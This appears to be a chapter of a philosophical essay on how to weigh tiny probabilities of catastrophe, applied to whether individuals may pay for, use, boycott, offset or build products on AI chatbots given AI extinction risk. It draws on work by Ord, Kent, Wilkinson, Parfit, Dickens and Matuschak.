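Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do address that question. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they say, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then the probability of the catastrophe is

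P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose that P(X|A) is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's own figure smaller would barely change the answer. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's reviewers, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by the LHC would cause a disaster. No human reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

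A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even physicists who know the stakes make mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The paper by Dar and colleagues needs about 30 steps to reach its bound. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

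The collider arguments had to be revised. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is biased evidence, since nobody survives to observe a destroyed planet. They corrected the argument by using how late the Earth formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction rested on a basic error. He argued that if catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate after the planets form, that rate cannot be inferred from the date the Earth formed. Ord and colleagues had used the corrected figure as an example of a repaired argument, but the repair was also flawed if Kent is right.

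The least certain number in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues imagine a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the LHC and a safety argument with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The LHC then stays within the limit only if P(X|not A) is below 0.15%, and they thought it overconfident to assume that without a further argument.

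It may not be overconfident, because an error in a safety report is not evidence that the machine is dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues similarly noted that the unusual assumptions that undermine the cosmic-ray bounds do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If there were no other safety argument, each of the four conditions for a strangelet disaster might still have only a 1 in 100 chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance of disaster would then be 1 in 100 million. Multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, this adds 1 in 100 billion to the total, the same figure as for the chatbot subscriber in the hypothetical example. The formula shows that nobody should believe a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰, but it does not establish the correct figure.

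A laboratory can also reduce the second term by using several arguments that would not all fail for the same reason. The LHC's defenders argued that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be charged and so would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and that dense stars would not have survived if neutral ones were dangerous. The collider would be a threat only if all three arguments were wrong.

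Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid every action, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to a catastrophe, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. For a collider, there is a possible mechanism, however unlikely it is to work.

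### Fanaticism

Both Kent's calculation and the formula assume that a possible outcome matters in proportion to its probability, however small, so a chance of one in a billion matters a thousandth as much as a chance of one in a million. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives an example in which this seems absurd. A donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, in which case the donor almost certainly lets someone die for nothing. Fanaticism is the view that, for any certain, finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good such that a gamble with that probability of producing it is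 better than the certain good.

Fanaticism is difficult to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, and she accepts. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each trade multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

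She can respond in three ways. She can accept that the last ticket really is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. She can refuse one of the trades, however large the gain and however small the extra risk, which they call timidity. Or she can deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. The same problem arises for harms. A reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering for vastly longer.

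Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has worse consequences than it first appears to. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can modify it so that, in 99% of the cases in which it would have worked, it saves 10,000 people, and in the other 1% it saves 999. She can repeat the change, each time saving ten times as many people in the good case and one fewer in the bad case. After a thousand changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this machine is no better than the original. It then also implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement, although each looks plainly worth making.

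Timidity can also make the best choice depend on places nobody can affect. If there is an upper limit to how much value the world can contain, saving lives on Earth might achieve almost nothing because a great many happy people live in another galaxy. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt. He admits that fanaticism is very counterintuitive, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

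These objections to the alternatives are serious, but someone can take Kent's arithmetic seriously without accepting fanaticism. Fanaticism is a claim about *every* probability, however small, and goods of unlimited size, while Kent multiplied one particular probability by 6 billion deaths. Someone could believe that value has an upper limit, or that chances below 1 in 10²⁰ don't matter, and still count the subscriber's one in 100 billion in full. The dispute matters more for someone who also counts future generations. On Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives, even a one in a quadrillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 lives.

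### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, suggested this in a letter in 1714. The French naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which is about the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die in the next day, a risk such men ignore. This threshold would be much too lax for laboratories, because it would let them disregard up to 800,000 expected deaths.

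In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. He argued that maximising expected value works well when luck evens out, as in Hansson's seat-belt example, but nobody lives long enough for luck to even out when the chance is one in 10 billion. Someone who takes a thousand such gambles still has only a one in 10 million chance of ever winning. Monton thinks that if she cares about how her life actually goes, she has good reason to ignore such small chances.

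Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people decide about their own lives. He replies that moral decisions are about how the world goes, which depends on the choices of a huge number of people. Gambles that almost never succeed for one person may succeed regularly across all of them. This reply needs adjusting for extinction, which can happen only once. But the small probabilities still accumulate, so a population that ignores tiny chances of catastrophe may end up facing a large one, and that is enough to undermine Monton's argument.

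A threshold is also difficult to define, because every possible future is very unlikely if described in enough detail. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, which could happen in a trillion slightly different and equally likely ways. Each has a probability of one in 20 trillion, so someone with a threshold of one in a trillion would ignore them all and treat extinction as impossible. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem with a version they call tail discounting, on which one ignores an outcome, except to break ties, only if the probability of an outcome *at least that bad* is below the threshold. They still reject the view because it remains timid.

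The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that people who discount small probabilities can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose, for example, someone ignores chances below 1 in 1,000, and a stranger offers her a penny to enter a two-stage draw. She has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the second stage, where she has a 1 in 20 chance of losing her house. The overall chance of losing it is 1 in 2,000, so she takes the penny. If she reaches the second stage, the chance rises to 1 in 20, and she will pay a great deal to get out. She could have predicted this before she started, but she ignored the risk because it was below her threshold.

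Kosonen also questions how much a threshold would change in practice. According to a *Summary* of her working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, many people reject longtermism, the view that the distant future should dominate present decisions, because it seems to depend on tiny probabilities of enormous value. She argues that discounting small probabilities does not defeat longtermism.

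### Ten million contributors

A threshold is least defensible when many people apply it separately to their own acts. Suppose that ten million people each add one in a billion to the chance of human extinction, and that each ignores any chance below one in a million. Nobody thinks she has anything to justify. Together they have created a risk of

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1%.

With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, or eight for each contributor. All of them have followed the rule correctly.

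Parfit illustrates this problem in *Reasons and Persons* with nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each of a reactor's many components might have a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If there are 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, there will be a catastrophe about every ten days. Parfit concluded that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it affects a very large number of people or when they take it a very large number of times. A contribution to the risk of extinction could meet both conditions.

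A defender of thresholds can reply that the engineers should have applied their threshold to the whole reactor, or to all the reactors, rather than to each component. Likewise, the ten million contributors should apply a threshold to what they do together. A 1% risk is far above any sensible threshold, so none of them may ignore their part in it.

This gives the right answer here, but it needs a rule for deciding who is in the group. If each contributor counts only the people on her own street, every group falls below the threshold and everyone is excused again. If the group includes everybody who ever takes a small risk of any kind, it reaches the threshold, and even everyday acts such as making toast need a justification. Another problem arises when a group is just below the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million and each person contributes a risk of one in a billion, 999 people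 may ignore their contributions. When one more person joins, all thousand contributions count, although the first 999 people are doing the same thing as before.

The problem of choosing a group is easier to solve than the problem at the edge. The ten million people all make the same event more likely, so the threshold can apply to the total probability of that event, whoever contributes to it. This doesn't require a joint project or a list of members. A laboratory would be excused if the total risk from colliders were below the threshold, but nobody who adds to a risk of 1% would be. The jump at the threshold remains, which is one reason to prefer having no threshold.

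### The size of the risk and the size of the change

People who say that worrying about AI means worrying about tiny probabilities often confuse the probability that AI causes a catastrophe with the marginal effect of one person's act on that probability.

Many researchers do not think the first number is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this to answer the charge that concern about AI is a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone controls another person's decisions by mentioning an enormous stake that is almost certainly imaginary. A risk with a median estimate of 5% or 10% does not fit that description. The formula from Ord and colleagues also matters much less for the overall risk from AI than for colliders, because a small chance of a flawed argument hardly changes an estimate of 10%.

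This answer works for a government or a company, whose decisions might change the risk noticeably. It does not settle the matter for the subscriber, because she changes the risk by only one in 100 billion. She needs to know whether she may ignore a tiny change in a large probability.

Tail discounting does not allow her to ignore the difference her subscription makes. If the chance of extinction is 5% without it and 5.000000001% with it, both probabilities are far above the threshold, so the difference counts at practically its full value. She could instead apply the threshold to the chance that *her* subscription is the one that causes the catastrophe. But if each person's contribution is tested separately in this way, ten million people can create a 1% risk for which nobody has to answer.

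The formula from Ord and colleagues does matter for this second number, in a way that makes the inefficacy objection harder to use. Suppose the subscriber argues that investors would replace any money she withheld, so that her effect on the risk is zero. That is her estimate if her argument is sound. If she is 90% sure of it, and would otherwise be responsible for 0.08 expected deaths, then her expected effect is

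0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 deaths.

To bring this down to the expected harm of a ten-mile drive, about a ten-millionth of a death, she would have to be roughly 99.9999% sure that investors would replace her money. The expected harm could also be lower if her money might make AI safer, but that is a different defence, and she would need some reason to believe it.

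## Paying for and using a chatbot

A subscriber can't be sure that investors would replace her money unless she knows how AI companies raise and spend money. Her use of a chatbot could speed up the development of more powerful models through the money she pays, the investment her payments attract, the data in her conversations, and the example she sets. Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects for a single user, but we can get some idea of their likely size.

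### What a company gains from one user

A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, but running the model for a heavy user may cost the company more than that. In *Against Vibes Part 2*, Bowman denies that subscriptions support the AI industry at all. He argues that investors and lenders keep it going and that most subscriptions appear to lose money. He thinks the industry would have just as much power if everyone on earth boycotted it.

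This is hard to believe, because investors fund AI companies in the hope of future customers. The revenue is no longer small either. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) that OpenAI's customers were paying at a rate of almost $70 billion a year. Bowman later added that usage figures might support continued investment, an argument he found "pretty compelling".

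Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, tries to estimate how much investment a company's extra revenue attracts. He assumes that an extra dollar of revenue raises a company's valuation by $7, a typical ratio for startups, and that companies raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation in new capital. On these assumptions, the extra dollar attracts between 35 cents and $1.40 of investment. Anthropic raised money in 2025 at a valuation of 36 times its revenue, and at that ratio the dollar attracts between $1.80 and $7.20.

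If this is roughly right, investors add to a subscriber's effect and invest less when she cancels. But Dickens looked for data on how funding depends on revenue and found nothing useful, and he accepts that investors may care much more about future products than about this year's sales. Extra money would also achieve little if a shortage of chips or electricity were holding a company back.

A company may also train later models on users' conversations, although users can often opt out. De Fine Licht (2025) says in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* that companies have a strong incentive to use what students write because it is high-quality human writing. One person's conversations are probably worth very little, since so many other people ask similar questions.

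The effect of a subscriber's example depends on how many people follow it. Suppose that each person who cancels leads r others to cancel, on average, and that each of them has the same influence. One cancellation then produces

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

cancellations in total, if r is below 1. With r = 0.2 the total is 1.25, and with r = 0.9 it is 10. Most people who cancel probably persuade almost nobody, so their example adds little to the direct effect. It matters much more when a campaign is already spreading.

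Someone who uses a chatbot for free uses the company's computing power and pays nothing. Bowman, who has free access to some paid models through his university, counts the cost to the industry as a small bonus. But free users still supply data and raise the usage figures that investors see, and a company that gives its product away presumably expects to gain from it. Free use may therefore speed up AI less than a subscription does, but there is no good reason to assume it slows AI down. A person who cancels her subscription and moves to the free version withholds her $240 but may not change the other effects.

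### A year's subscription in numbers

The calculation below uses OpenAI's revenue for scale and assumes a figure for added risk, since nobody has estimated how much risk a single company creates.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $240 a year | Sourced: $20 a month, from Dickens |
| Company's revenue | $70 billion a year | Sourced: Axios, from unnamed sources |
| Risk of human extinction that a year of the company's work adds | 1 percentage point | Stipulated |
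| Deaths in an extinction | 8.3 billion | Stipulated: about the present world population |
| Life that each person would lose | 40 years | Stipulated |
| Time the chatbot saves the subscriber | 1 hour a week | Stipulated |

The subscriber provides 240 ÷ 70 billion, or about 3.4 billionths, of the company's revenue. The added risk amounts to 0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million expected deaths, so her average share is

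83,000,000 × 3.4/1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.28 expected deaths a year.

At 40 years each, that is about 11 years of life. (The hypothetical example at the start gave 0.08 deaths because it used a tenth of the risk and divided it among fewer dollars.) As Parfit showed, however, a share of the total can be a poor guide to what one person's act does. The result changes greatly with the marginal effect:

| Marginal effect compared with the average share | Expected deaths a year | Expected loss of life |
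|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.28 | 11 years |
| A hundredth | 0.0028 | 6 weeks |
| Zero | 0 | None |
| A hundredth, but reducing the risk | −0.0028 | 6 weeks gained |

The effect could be as small as a hundredth if most of her payment covers the cost of serving her and current revenue has little influence on investors. It could be zero if the company already has more money than it can usefully spend. Her payment could also reduce the risk. When Jeffrey Ladish announced in 2023 that he would donate to offset his ChatGPT subscription, one reader replied that steady income from customers might make OpenAI less reckless by reducing its dependence on venture capital. Some people also think that paying the most careful company helps. Dickens considers this possible but suspects that speeding up even Anthropic is harmful. He rejects the argument that a payment does good because part of it funds safety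 research, since the payment also speeds up everything else the company does.

A subscriber who doesn't know which row is correct has to weigh them all. Suppose she gives a 5% chance to the first, 45% to the second, 40% to the third and 10% to the last. Her expected effect is then about 0.015 deaths, or seven months of life lost, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the first row. A similar chance of an equally large benefit would offset most of this harm, but she would need some evidence for that benefit.

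Saving an hour a week gives her 52 hours a year. Eleven years of life is about 100,000 hours, so the time she saves exceeds the expected loss only if her marginal effect is less than about 1/2,000 of the average share. If the company adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk instead of a whole point, her effect can be as high as 1/20 of that share. This comparison treats an hour saved as equal to an hour of somebody's life, which is generous to her. It also allows her convenience to justify a danger to other people, which Hansson would not accept without a fair system of exchange.

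For many people, a chatbot does more than save time. A doctor might use one to catch a mistaken diagnosis, which benefits the patient too. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (Ladish, 2023) raises the concern that people worried about AI would harm their own cause by giving up such tools, because they would become less effective in research and policy. This is a good argument for people who do that work, but few subscribers do.

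The most important inputs to the calculation are guesses, so it cannot settle whether a subscription is wrong. But it does imply that someone who accepts a risk of anything like one percentage point can defend the subscription only if she has reason to think that her marginal effect is far below her average share, or that her use of the chatbot does substantial good.

### De Fine Licht on universities

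De Fine Licht asks whether a single university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI because of the harms involved in producing it. He discusses climate damage, badly paid data workers and privacy rather than catastrophic risk, but he examines the same kinds of argument. Some depend on the difference the university makes, and others on the principle that it should not take part in a harmful practice even if it makes no difference.

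He thinks the difference-making arguments fail because companies train general-purpose models for everyone, and would train the same models even if one university restricted its students. He considers Parfit's warning against ignoring small effects and Broome's appeal to expected harm, but concludes that the university's contribution to the risk of climate change is "effectively zero" in practice. It is also unclear whether a ban would reduce use, since students might carry on in secret. He adds that AI could reduce emissions elsewhere, for instance by cutting mobile networks' power consumption by an expected 10–15%.

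His claim about size does not apply well to catastrophic risk. A contribution can be a negligible part of a problem and still be large compared with the reasons for making it. Suppose a university spends $3 million a year on chatbots. On the stipulated figures, its average share of the expected harm is about 3,600 deaths. If its marginal effect is only a ten-thousandth of that, the spending still causes 0.36 expected deaths a year. That harm is not "effectively zero", though it might be acceptable for the sake of the students' education.

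The point about training has a similar weakness. The model students use today already exists, much as the chicken in the shop is already dead, but their university's payments help finance the next model. These payments may make a difference only when they reach certain totals, just as a shop orders more chickens only after it has sold enough of them.

Other parts of his case apply better here. He observes that AI may reduce emissions, and one could similarly claim that it may reduce other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, which could make the overall effect of a payment positive. Just as students may evade a ban, a user who cancels may move to a rival company, with much the same result.

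The participation arguments draw on Kutz's account of complicity, on Nefsky, and on the idea that a university should follow only rules that every university could follow. De Fine Licht replies that the wrongs are not essential to AI, because a company can pay its data workers properly and use cleaner energy. This reply is weaker when the danger comes from making systems more powerful. A company that wants to build superhuman AI cannot remove that danger by changing suppliers, although it could take better precautions.

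He also argues that the participation arguments apply to computers too. The minerals in computers and servers often come from mines that pollute the land and exploit workers. If taking part in such harms gives a university a strong reason to ban generative AI, he says, it also gives it a strong reason to ban computers. Because a university can hardly function without computers, he considers this conclusion absurd and rejects the arguments that lead to it.

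But the argument he sets out concludes only that a university has a strong *pro tanto* reason for restrictions. It is not absurd to say that there is a strong reason against buying computers but that the need for them outweighs it. Whether the need for chatbots outweighs the reason against them depends on how much they help. His objection therefore works against the view that participation settles the matter, but not against the view that it is one consideration among several. The participation argument is weak for most individual subscribers anyway, since they have not joined the company's project in Kutz's sense.

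### Paying to cancel the risk

De Fine Licht suggests that universities could pay for carbon offsets and keep using AI. Ladish applied the same idea to existential risk. In March 2023 he expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT Plus over two years, so he decided to give $240 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about existential risk from AI, and GovAI, which works on regulation. He hoped that a public and costly commitment would help people who share his concern to coordinate. He admitted that he had no principled reason for matching his spending dollar for dollar.

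Dickens tries to calculate the right amount. He assumes that AI safety charities spend between $30 million and $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would cancel the harm that all AI companies do. The total cost is then somewhere between $300 million and $10 billion. Suppose it is $5 billion, that a dollar of revenue leads to 70 cents of extra spending by AI companies, and that these companies spend $66 billion a year altogether, which was his forecast for 2026. The donation needed for each dollar of subscription is

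$0.70 ÷ $66 billion × $5 billion ≈ $0.05.

His full model, which allows every input to vary, has a median of $0.06. Its mean is $0.87, because the true figure has a small chance of being far higher. He rounded the mean up and decided to give an extra $240 a year.

The mean is a sensible guide for someone who maximises expected value, but it depends heavily on unlikely cases. If all of OpenAI's customers gave 87 cents for every dollar they paid, they would raise about $61 billion a year, far more than the $10 billion at the top of Dickens's range for cancelling the harm of the whole industry. The forecast of $66 billion also looks too low, since OpenAI's revenue alone may now exceed it. A more fundamental problem is that the model depends on the assumption that enough money could make AI safe, which Dickens calls "clearly false". This problem is limited, because a subscriber only needs to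 cancel her own small addition to the risk, and a little money might reduce the risk slightly even if no amount could eliminate it.

Even a donation of the right size may not make the subscription permissible. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when reducing risk can justify an act that would otherwise impose too much of it. Berkey (2024), who criticises their view, describes one of their main cases in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* A man's boat releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected death from cancer downstream. If he also runs a machine that extracts 100 units, the people downstream are in no more danger than if he had stayed at home, and his trip is permissible.

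The man's pollution is harder to justify in two variants of the case. In the first, the people downstream had already paid him to extract 100 units, so he cannot count that work as an offset for his own pollution, because he owed it to them anyway. In the second, he has no machine, but he pays his neighbour Ned, who was about to release 100 units, to stay at home. The river then contains no more toxin than it would have otherwise. Barry and Cullity still think the man acts wrongly, because he takes credit for stopping someone else's wrongdoing and then does the same thing himself. They call removing the pollutant *sequestering* and preventing another person's pollution *forestalling*, and argue that in general only sequestering justifies a risky act.

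An offset must also protect the people put at risk. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity describe Greg, who pollutes one town's river and cleans another's. He cannot justify the danger to the first town by the benefit to the second. But a person can change who suffers harm without making anyone's prospects worse. If a lottery will decide who suffers, shaking the bag before the draw probably changes the victim but leaves everyone's chances the same.

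Donations to AI safety do well on this condition, because an extinction would kill everybody, so the donation protects the same people whom the subscription endangers. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a donation is useless if the catastrophe happens before it takes effect. With greenhouse gases, a short delay matters little. Barry and Cullity calculate that if a person's offsets take effect a year after emissions that would otherwise last a thousand years, Broome's estimate of six months of lost life falls to about four hours.

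Such a donation is harder to classify as sequestering or forestalling. Funding technical safety research resembles using the toxin extractor, since the research could make AI less dangerous no matter who builds it. Funding campaigns to slow companies down resembles paying Ned. Ladish supported GovAI partly because regulation might give researchers more time, but on Barry and Cullity's view, he would get little credit for that.

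Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity are too strict about forestalling. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units, extracting another 100 costs $100, and Ned will stay home if paid $50. If the man spends $100 on extraction, Ned goes boating too, and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned $50 and spends $50 on extracting 50 units, it ends up with 1,050. Barry and Cullity permit the first plan and forbid the second, even though the second costs the same and is safer for everyone downstream. Berkey proposes that the man should spend at least what full extraction would cost, in whatever way most reduces the total risk.

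This is more plausible, and it would let a subscriber support whichever kind of safety work is most effective. But Berkey's view requires a price for full extraction, and nobody knows what that would be for AI. If extraction is impossible, he thinks the man may not go boating at all. The subscriber faces the same difficulty only if her subscription would be wrong without an offset. If it adds very little to the risk and does some good, she doesn't need an offset.

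Instead of offsetting, a subscriber could both cancel the chatbot and donate the $240 she saves. Barry and Cullity accept that someone who offsets still has to explain why she doesn't do this. The usual answer is that the chatbot is worth more than $240 to her, but that is a good answer only if the benefit is large enough to justify whatever risk remains.

### Boycotts

An organised boycott may take away enough revenue at once to change a company's plans, and its organisers can tell the company what would bring customers back. Someone who quietly cancels does neither, and the company may assume that she found the product too expensive.

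The best-documented case is QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI that started in January 2026 and grew after the company made a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February. Euronews (2026) quoted the campaign as saying that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI had then agreed to "any lawful purpose". The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reported that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous rate, that downloads fell by 13%, and that the campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures.

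These numbers give only a rough idea of the financial effect, because a person can sign without ever having paid, or delete the app and keep her subscription. If all 2.5 million people had cancelled a $240 subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or about 0.9% of the revenue that Axios reported in September. The true loss was probably smaller.

The money also may not have left the industry. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) linked the rise of Anthropic's chatbot to the boycott. Moving to Claude made sense for people who objected to the Pentagon deal, because it rewarded the company that had refused. For someone worried about extinction, switching helps only if a dollar spent on Claude adds less to the risk of catastrophe than a dollar spent on ChatGPT, or if the prospect of losing customers makes other companies more careful.

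A boycott aimed at catastrophic risk would therefore need different demands. Its organizers could ask people to stop paying any company that builds the most powerful models, but that is a lot to ask of people who rely on chatbots at work. Or they could ask one company for a specific precaution, such as testing by independent experts before each release, and promise to end the boycott when the company agrees. Large customers are better placed to make such demands. De Fine Licht thinks universities acting together could influence AI companies, which want them as clients and need to recruit their graduates.

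An individual has most reason to join a cancellation campaign when it could plausibly grow large enough to make the company give in, because her cancellation might then be decisive or, on Nefsky's account, help without being decisive.

### Responsibility as a citizen

A user can also press for laws that would apply to every company. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people share responsibility for AI both as users and as members of the public. She builds on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about clothes made in sweatshops. Young thought legal liability, which assigns blame for past acts, could not deal with injustices that arise from the ordinary behaviour of many people. In her view, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce such an injustice shares a responsibility to change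 them, and those with more power have to do more.

Buddeberg adds the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people are jointly responsible for finding problems, discussing them, and making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. On this view, a subscriber cannot simply leave the danger to AI companies and regulators. She should help ensure that regulators have adequate rules and that people who will live with the consequences have a say in those rules.

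This approach has an advantage over a duty to cancel. Buddeberg observes that most people in rich countries could easily buy fewer cheap clothes, but AI is now almost impossible to avoid in many areas of life. A law requiring every company to meet the same safety standard would not depend on customers' willpower, and companies couldn't escape it by taking one another's customers. This approach also fits the Delphi study, whose experts assigned much more responsibility to governments and developers than to users.

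Most of Buddeberg's examples concern injustice, such as the treatment of the people who label training data. She also mentions the danger from military AI and favours slowing AI development by law so that people keep control of it. Her argument can be extended to catastrophic risk. If a few companies expose everyone to a chance of extinction without a fair procedure, that is itself an injustice, and it affects people who cannot object.

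One citizen's vote or letter, however, makes as little difference as one subscription. Buddeberg replies that the duty to fight injustice does not depend only, or even mainly, on the chance of success, and that collective action at least keeps people aware of the problem. But if a small chance of success doesn't excuse a citizen from political action, it is unclear why a small chance should excuse a customer from cancelling. Expected value is a better reason for putting politics first. A good law could reduce the whole risk, so even a tiny chance of helping to pass one may be worth more than withholding $240 from a single company.

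A subscriber can both campaign for regulation and cancel her subscription. Campaigning is valuable, but it does not undo the effect of her payments. If each year's subscription really takes weeks of life from other people in expectation, she still needs a reason to pay for it.

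## Designing and publicising products built on AI models

A designer who builds software on a company's language model pays the company, much as a subscriber does, and her product may bring the company many more customers. She also shows other designers what they could build, which few subscribers do.

### Matuschak's reading software

In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, the interface designer Andy Matuschak (2023) asked whether he should build software on AI models at all. He invents tools for reading and learning, and public donations fund his research. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, gave him ideas for new reading software but also alarmed him. In his working notes, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023), he wrote that he wanted to see artificial general intelligence in his lifetime but thought that models were improving faster than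 people could learn to cope with them. He feared that if he decided to have no part in systems built on these models, he would more or less be giving up his career.

His main worries were sudden mass unemployment, cyberattacks, concentration of power and accidents. He thought these were serious even without uncontrollable superintelligent systems, which also worried him. He doesn't accept any single moral theory, so he took what he found useful from several.

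Matuschak started with utilitarianism. An acquaintance told him that he was "just not that important", because AI was already moving so fast that nobody would notice any acceleration he caused. Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but that it left out three indirect effects. Young designers look up to him, and his example might lead some of them into AI careers. Startups copy his work, and he depends on this, because he does research and leaves it to others to turn it into products. Successful copies also attract investors, few of whom seem to care about the ethics of AI. He could reduce these effects by avoiding hype and writing openly about harms, but he couldn't eliminate them. He concluded that any AI project of his needed a large benefit to justify it, at least if he made it public.

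He therefore committed not to publish or deploy an AI-based system unless he thought it likely to be of significant social benefit, and not to promote other people's systems uncritically on social media. He also promised to give the public some say before he released his first AI project, and to collect people's stories of how AI had affected them. He ruled out any system that was likely to directly put many people out of work, that someone could use directly as a weapon, or that could cause a disastrous accident. This excluded self-driving cars, although he knew they might save many lives. He judged the reading software acceptable for the time being.

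Matuschak called these conclusions tentative and expected to revise them. A year later, in the talk *How Might We Learn?* (2024), he said AI had helped him make progress on a problem he had been stuck on for years. He showed designs for an assistant that watches a learner work, finds relevant textbook pages and writes practice questions about the learner's own project. He still said he would not feel comfortable researching more powerful frontier models. In 2023 he had set a very high bar for appearing as a featured guest at AI events. UCSD Design Lab's *AI and the New Information Age* (2024) advertised him as a speaker in a series of such events. He may have thought the talk met the bar, especially since the ethics of AI was one of the series' themes.

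By November 2024 he was building something. *A primitive for enabling environments* (2024) describes his work with Ozzie Kirkby on software that turns the passages a reader highlights into questions that help her remember them. He wrote frankly that language models were still bad at this, which fits his promise to avoid hype, but he also planned to release the code and data, which makes copying easier. The two later published their results in *Can LLMs create lasting flashcards from readers' highlights?*

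This work stays within the limits he set in 2023, since a study aid is unlikely to put many people out of work or cause a disaster. However, the limits depend heavily on his judgment of what counts as a significant benefit, and he has an obvious interest in the answer.

### How much influence adds

The calculation for a subscriber whose example leads others to cancel also applies to a designer whose example leads others to build. If each person who adopts the idea persuades r others on average, and r is below 1, the total effect is 1/(1 − r) times the direct effect.

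A well-known designer persuades more people than his imitators do. Suppose that he inspires 40 others to build something similar, and that each of them and everyone after them inspires half a person on average. The total number of products is then

1 + 40/(1 − 0.5) = 81.

Suppose also that each product brings an AI company $2,400 a year, as much as ten chatbot subscriptions. On the figures stipulated for the subscriber, with a marginal effect of a hundredth of the average share, one product causes 0.028 expected deaths a year, and all 81 cause about 2.3. The effect looked negligible when he considered only his own product, but it needs a substantial justification once all 81 are counted.

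But this assumes that none of the imitators would have built anything without him. If nine-tenths of them would have built similar products anyway, he adds only 4 people at the first step and each of them adds 0.05, so the total falls from 81 products to about 5. If others would have started a year later without him, he is responsible for at most a year of their work. In April 2023 few designers had worked with GPT-4, and a good example could still change what designers did. OpenAI's customers now pay it tens of billions of dollars a year, so most people who might see such an example have probably seen many others.

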